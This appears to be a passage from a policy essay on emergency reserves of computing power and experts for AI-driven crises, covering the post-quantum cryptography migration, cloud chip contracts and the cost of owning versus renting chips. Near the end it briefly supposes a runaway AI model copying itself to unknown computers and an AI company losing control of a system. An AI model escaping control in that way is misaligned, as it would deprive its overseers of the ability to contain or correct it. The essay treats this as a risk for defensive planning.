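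In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They expected hospitals and water plants to be among the targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of these companies sell defences against such attacks, but the rise in attacks that British officials reported in November suggests they were right about the timing. Because those attackers mostly exploited well-known weaknesses, installing existing patches would have helped defenders more than access to Mythos.

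Some of the clearest results from a restricted model come from Anthropic's own researchers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks they found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin.

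Neither attack affected any system in use. Finding the flaw in HAWK was still valuable because its designers can repair or abandon the scheme before anyone depends on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new ones. But the researchers worked for the company that made the model and needed no outside approval, so their success is evidence of the model's abilities, not of how well an access programme works.

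### A replacement finished in advance

Public-key cryptography has a replacement that was ready before the original failed. Computers use public-key cryptography mainly to agree on a secret key over an open network (key establishment) and to prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender (digital signatures). RSA and the other common methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s, though their estimates vary widely.

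NIST, the US standards agency, completed its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). ML-KEM is for key establishment, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

A different threat arrived first, on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics.

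The companies had already told the US government, which issued a public warning on 2 December. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't work out how long officials had to prepare.

NIST developed its cryptographic standards to prepare for quantum computers, but they could equally be used against weaknesses found by AI, and they had been available for more than two years. Without them, cryptographers would have had to design and test new methods while attackers looked for the same weaknesses.

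### The dates for switching

In 2022 the US government set a 2035 target for moving its systems to post-quantum cryptography (The Hacker News, 2026). An executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), set an earlier date for the most important civilian systems. The rest still have until 2035 under a budget office memo, according to Encryption Consulting. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for national security purchases and for Google.

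| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | first half of 2027, critical ones earlier |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Most important US civilian systems, key establishment | end of 2030 |
| US government contractors, under a planned rule | end of 2030 |
| Most important US civilian systems, signatures | end of 2031 |
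| All US civilian agencies' systems | 2035 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch several years from now. They are young companies with many engineers, so an agency with 30-year-old software probably could not match their new date.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the government's call the same day. Their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) sets no common deadline. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a measured approach for most others.

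No official can order a new encryption standard into use everywhere the way a president can order oil out of a reserve, because each bank, hospital and phone maker has to replace its own software. A connection can use the new method only when both ends support it.

### Why the switch takes years

An organisation first has to find every place it uses the old methods, including in equipment it bought years ago and cannot update. It then has to pay for and test replacements. The new signatures are also much longer. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common size of RSA, according to Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. A small device built for short signatures may not have room for the longer ones.

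GAO examined whether 24 large federal agencies had prepared for the switch by listing their vulnerable cryptography, estimating the funding they need and planning tests. None had fully done so. The agencies lacked cryptography experts, and many had no process for making the list. GAO published these findings in October 2026, but they come from a confidential September 2025 report, so some agencies have probably made progress since. The NSA has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

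For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. That should give them more time if a weakness reduces the computing power an attack needs, but it would help little if someone found a fast way to break RSA at any key size.

Delay is especially costly for long-lived secrets, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it years later. Let B be the number of years until attackers can break the old method, and S the number of years the data must stay secret. To protect everything it sends from now on, an organisation has to start using the new method before it sends any data that attackers could read too early. If S is smaller than B, it has

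B − S

years to switch. If medical records must stay secret for ten years and attackers need 12 to break the encryption, a hospital has two years. If it takes four, two years' worth of records will be exposed too early. A discovery that cuts B from 12 to eight makes the records it sends today unsafe already, and no later switch can protect the copies that attackers have made.

Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can forge one until someone breaks the signing method. That may be why the executive order allows an extra year for them. Equipment with a built-in signature check is an exception, and the NSA warns that buying the wrong kind now could require costly hardware replacement later.

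### Weaknesses in the replacement

AI may also find flaws in the new standards. Days before the December announcement, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the regular grids of points on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based. The results do not break either standard in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NSA kept both standards in its guidance. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, so organisations can use it for signatures instead, but the first three standards include no alternative to ML-KEM for key establishment.

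A backup is most valuable when it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the original. Suppose the old method has a 10% chance of failing in the next five years and the new one has a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. But if the AI progress that breaks the old method also raises the new one's chance of failing to 30%, the chance that both fail is 3%, six times as high.

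For this reason, security specialists want organisations to build systems in which they can change the encryption method without rebuilding everything else. NIST issued updated guidance on this in June 2026, according to its publication list, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. An agency that keeps its list of vulnerable systems up to date after this switch could start the next one without having to find those systems again.

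## Which features carry over to AI emergencies

The older reserves worked because of conditions in their industries. Airlines wanted government business, river heights were easy to measure, and companies that borrowed oil could repay it with other oil. Some of these conditions also hold for computers and experts.

### Promises from cloud companies

Airlines promise aircraft because the business they get in return is usually worth more than an occasional activation costs them. A cloud company would make the same calculation, and the result would depend on the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in April 2026, half of the providers in a survey were sold out even for an order of 64 chips, and customers had already booked new capacity into August or September. A company that can sell all its capacity gains little from a government contract that could force it to let down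 its customers.

By late November, sellers were looking for customers. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips in its data centres, had cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A government would probably get better terms by signing a multi-year contract in a market like that than by waiting for the next shortage.

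Most federal ticket business is open only to airlines in the reserve fleet, and a similar rule could limit federal cloud contracts to companies that join a computing reserve. The rule would have less effect on a company that sells mainly to AI developers. SpaceX, for example, collects billions of dollars a month in rent from Anthropic and Google, so it could more easily do without federal customers.

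### Calling up machines in stages

The air fleet's stages work because part of the fleet is useful by itself. Part of a reserve of chips is also useful for running a finished model, since 500 chips can process about half as many questions as 1,000. But retraining a large model takes at least twice as long with half the chips, and may be impossible with too few.

A computing reserve could base its stages on how much harm each interruption does. The table shows how this might work for a hypothetical provider with 50,000 chips.

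| Stage | Work that stops | Extra chips freed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | none, because these chips are idle | 2,500 | minutes |
| II | data processing with no deadline | 7,500 | under an hour |
| III | training runs, after engineers save a copy | 20,000 | a few hours |

The other 20,000 chips run live services, such as hospital records, and are not part of the reserve. The first two stages would free 10,000 chips without pausing any training.

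### Steady use

Steady orders keep a munitions line's workers and suppliers in place, and ships that have sailed recently are less likely to break down. Regular use would also help a computing reserve, because engineers forget procedures, user accounts expire and software needs updating. Participants in the IDA exercise suggested that, between crises, a national computing reserve could store useful information or coordinate agencies. Those tasks would keep staff occupied but, unlike running real computing jobs, would not give them practice with the machines.

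However, steady use does not provide spare capacity. A shell factory running at 14% of its full rate can increase output sevenfold once it has the workers and parts, but a busy data centre can take on emergency work only by interrupting other work.

### Tests without warning

Surprise tests probably carry over best. They work for ships because many faults stay hidden until someone starts the engine. In a computing reserve, a test might reveal an expired password, a network rule that blocks outside users, or a manager who can't be reached on weekends.

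Testing is also cheap. Borrowing 1,000 chips for six hours at $11 an hour costs $66,000, plus compensation for interrupted customers, whereas a test of one reserve ship cost about $800,000 in 1993. The organisers would call a provider without warning and measure how long an outside team took to produce a correct answer to a realistic problem. Occasionally they should call several providers at once, because in a real wave of attacks many agencies would need the same engineers. ENISA could likewise test the EU's contracted experts by calling a team to a simulated attack.

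### Triggers without a long record

The flood trigger in Bangladesh relied on a river gauge and decades of records, and the payments did some good even after a false alarm. AI emergencies have no comparable record. Britain's public warning about AI-assisted attacks came roughly two months after the attacks began to rise. AI companies' own test results can give earlier warning, but they show what a model can do rather than whether anyone is using it to attack, and the companies decide when to publish the results.

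Governments could still automate the cheap preparations. For example, if five hospitals or utilities reported the same kind of break-in within a day, providers would automatically open accounts for the response team, load the models it needs and save copies of training runs, without stopping anybody's work. If each alert costs $200,000 and one in ten is real, the government spends $2 million on preparation for each real emergency. This is worth the money if the earlier start prevents more than $2 million of damage, which seems likely in an attack on several hospitals. An official would still decide whether to interrupt paying customers.

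### Repaying borrowed machine time

An oil exchange can fix its repayment terms at the start because oil can be stored and one barrel can replace another. Computing time cannot be stored, but chips used in an emergency are in almost the same condition afterward. The people who need repayment are the researchers and customers whose work stopped.

The government could promise extra machine time later to users whose time it takes in an emergency. Suppose it takes 100 chip-hours from a researcher and promises 125 later. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 24% between mid-October and late November, according to Parekh. After such a fall, the 125 hours would cost as much as 95 did at the start. Rents can also rise, so the government would be taking a risk. Later machine time would not help a researcher who had missed a deadline, so some users would need cash or an exemption.

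A computing agreement also needs a return date, since the military kept some airliners for nine months during and after the Gulf War. Governments could return the machines after 30 days unless an official renews the order. For contracted experts, governments would have to agree in advance who pays for extra days if one month of heavy work uses up the year's budget.

### How quickly chips age

Crude oil keeps for decades, though some of it becomes gassy. Chips also last a fairly long time. As Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, although they still worked. On one research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of one model and 0.82% of a newer model per year. At those rates, a reserve of 10,000 chips would lose 36 to 82 a year, but the rates are based on only six replacements.

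The value of AI chips falls much faster. Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them for about $5 an hour, roughly half its price for Blackwell chips. Investors disagree about how long a useful life companies should assume. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The investor Michael Burry believes that large technology firms assume lives that are too long. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) does not find their estimates unreasonable.

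How long a chip stays useful in a reserve depends on the job. Suppose that searching a country's hospital software for known types of flaw takes 10,000 chips for a week, and that better models and software halve the computing needed each year. Three years later, the same search would take 1,250 chips for a week, so the original 10,000 could run eight such searches in that time. An economist quoted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) says businesses are already finding that cheap models are good enough for much of their work. But Phillips attributes part of the fall in AI prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the computing needed per task has probably fallen less than prices have.

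Even as AI gets cheaper, old chips may be unable to run the newest model, which may need more memory and faster connections between chips. Old chips also lose software support. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for one generation of chips from new versions of its main programming software, eight years after those chips launched. A reserve could manage this by replacing a sixth of its chips each year and using the older ones for fixed jobs. But in a reserve of 10,000 chips, only about 1,700 would be less than a year old, so it would still need a contract for emergencies that require the newest model at scale.

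### When every machine is busy

Ten thousand chips are less than 0.05% of the 23.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2027. But a provider that has rented out all its chips can hand some over only by taking them from a customer.

The obvious way to free up computing capacity in an emergency is to interrupt low-priority jobs, but the provider must already have that right in its customers' contracts. SpaceX rents chips to large AI companies under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice, which is useful to an investor but far too slow for an emergency. A clause allowing interruption within an hour, in return for lower rent, would make the same chips usable in an emergency.

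### Emergencies that last hours

In the UK institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network with no human defenders in about five hours. If a government took a day to approve a request for help, an attack at that speed would be over before the first machine or expert arrived. The reserve could still help the attacker's next targets, because a wave of attacks can go on for months.

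The response team could keep a few machines permanently available, with the models loaded and access already approved. NITRD lists standby resources and pre-approved access among the goals of the federal pilot office. Although faster deliveries reduce the amount of water that must be stored locally, they don't reduce the number of machines the team must keep on standby. A team that needs 500 chips on the first morning must have all 500 on standby, whether the contracted machines arrive in three hours or three days.

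### Secret work

To use commercial chips for classified work, the government would have to clear particular sites before an emergency. The government is also adding chips at its own sites, and Carroll names Stratus as one programme doing this, according to CSET. Carroll expects better chips and software to narrow the security gap between government and commercial centres, but emergency planners cannot count on this yet.

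Clearing a site in advance also makes the reserve less flexible. A contract for any 10,000 chips becomes a contract for chips in one or two particular buildings, and a power cut or cyberattack could disable them. The reserve would therefore need at least two sites, preferably with different owners and power supplies.

The government can also treat less work as secret. Hospitals and banks mostly run commercial software, and many engineers without security clearances already have access to the code. Repairs to that software could run on well-protected commercial machines, leaving the classified chips for military models and intelligence.

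### Suppliers with a stake in the emergency

If an AI company loses control of a system, its own engineers probably understand that system best. But the company would also have reasons to play down the danger, since admitting it could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its share price. A business that rents chips to the company might have a stake too. For example, SpaceX could lose rent if Anthropic had to shut down a system running on rented SpaceX chips.

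The government could hardly manage without the company's engineers, but it can limit what they decide. They could explain and operate the system while people from outside the company judged whether the danger was over. The oil reserve's repair project, in which the contractor checked its own work, shows the risk of giving both jobs to the same people.

Rival AI companies have suitable experts but might benefit from keeping a competitor shut down. Staff from a government testing institute or a university would be better placed to make the final judgement, if the government had already arranged their access. The government should also check what its suppliers have in common. Anthropic and Google are competitors, but both rent chips from SpaceX, so a problem at one SpaceX site could affect both.

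### A remedy that does not exist yet

A reserve can speed up delivery of an existing remedy, such as the new encryption standards. If a runaway model had copied itself to unknown computers, there might be no reliable way to find every copy. In that case, 10,000 more chips would help only if someone had a promising method to run on them.

A reserve can still speed up the search for a remedy, as the COVID-19 consortium did for drug research. This works best when researchers can split the search into many separate trials, for instance by testing thousands of possible repairs to a program. Before the emergency, the government can pay for research into containment and prepare partial measures, such as a practised way to disconnect a data centre, though it cannot be sure that any of these will be enough.

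### Owning 10,000 chips or renting them

Suppose a government wants 10,000 current Nvidia chips for emergencies. They come in racks of 72, so it needs 139 racks. IntuitionLabs, which compiles chip prices, cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install a rack, or $792 million for all 139. Running a rack costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year, including power and staff. The table uses the middle of that range, a six-year useful life and 4% interest on half the purchase price, which is roughly the chips' average value over their life.

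| Cost of owning | Per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase and installation, over six years | $132 million |
| Interest | $16 million |
| Power, staff and other running costs | $45 million |
| Total | $193 million |

The alternative is a contract under which the government pays a yearly retainer, plus a daily rent when it uses the chips. At $11 per chip per hour, the middle of SpaceX's new price range for small clusters, 10,000 chips cost $2.64 million a day. Large customers already pay about the same rate.

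No public contract gives a price for the retainer, so it has to be assumed. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly income from five-year contracts at $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt of capacity. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need 20 megawatts and earn their owner $194 million to $374 million a year. Customers who accept interruptions might want a discount of about 10%, which would cost the owner $19 million to $37 million a year. A retainer of $30 million is therefore plausible.

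Let O be the yearly cost of owning, K the retainer and r the daily rent. Owning becomes cheaper when the number of days of use in a year exceeds

(O − K)/r.

Here that is (193 − 30)/2.64, or about 62 days. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Days of use a year at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| As above | 62 |
| Chips stay useful for three years | 112 |
| Installed rack costs $4.2 million | 47 |
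| Rent is $14.24 an hour | 48 |
| Retainer is $100 million a year | 35 |

The $4.2 million rack price is based on a lower estimate that IntuitionLabs also cites, with the same installation cost. The $14.24 rent was the highest on-demand price IntuitionLabs found at the three largest cloud companies in September. If the government also had to build a data centre, owning would cost more and the break-even point would come later.

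Sixty-two days is a lot for an emergency reserve. If an emergency came once every five years and lasted 60 days, the average would be 12 days a year. The contract would then cost about $62 million a year, less than a third of the cost of owning. That saving depends on the provider renting the chips to others between emergencies. If the provider had to keep them idle, the retainer would need to cover nearly all of its costs, and the government would save little or nothing.

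A government with enough regular work to keep 10,000 chips of its own busy all year might get its reserve at little extra cost, as long as it could interrupt that work in an emergency. Buying the same computing on five-year contracts would cost at least $194 million a year, slightly more than owning the chips does.

### A wave of software attacks

If criminals used AI to break into hospitals through flaws in widely used software, a response team would need models to search code, examine records of the break-ins and test repairs. The team could divide this work among many small groups of chips, which would not have to be in one place. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in November that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

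Renting 2,000 chips for 30 days at $11 an hour each would cost $16 million. A $6 million retainer would bring the total for a year with one such emergency to $22 million, compared with $39 million a year to own the chips. If older chips were good enough, renting H200s at $5 an hour each would cut the rent to $7 million. A rental contract is the better choice, along with perhaps 200 owned chips for the first hours, which would cost about $4 million a year.

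The owned chips can be older ones if they are only used to find known types of flaw. They would be less useful against attackers with a newer model that finds flaws the old one misses. Once the team has written the repairs, the remaining delay is the time hospitals take to install them. If attacks became so frequent that the team needed the machines for more than 62 days every year, the government would do better to buy them or take a long lease.

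### A model that needs retraining quickly

Suppose an enemy changes the shape of its drones, and a military model no longer recognises them. Retraining it takes 10,000 chips for two weeks. At $11 per chip per hour, the rent is $37 million, and the retainer brings the year's total to $67 million. If the rent doubled, the total would be $104 million, still well below the cost of owning idle chips.

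The contract must be much more specific than in the hospital case. The chips must work together as one cluster, so a promise of 1,000 chips at each of ten sites would not help. Musk said that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive even as small deployments became cheaper. The military would also have to choose the site and clear it for classified work in advance, since clearing it could easily take longer than the retraining.

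An experienced crew matters too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to Zeoli. At the same rate per chip, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. Engineers can usually restart from a saved copy, but a crew that had never practised on that cluster could lose days.

If the military already trains models regularly, its own cluster is probably the better reserve for emergency retraining. The site is already cleared, the crew knows the machines, and routine training can stop within hours. If the military trains models only occasionally, a contract for a particular cleared cluster would cost much less, but the military would have to run unannounced tests to know whether retraining could start in time.
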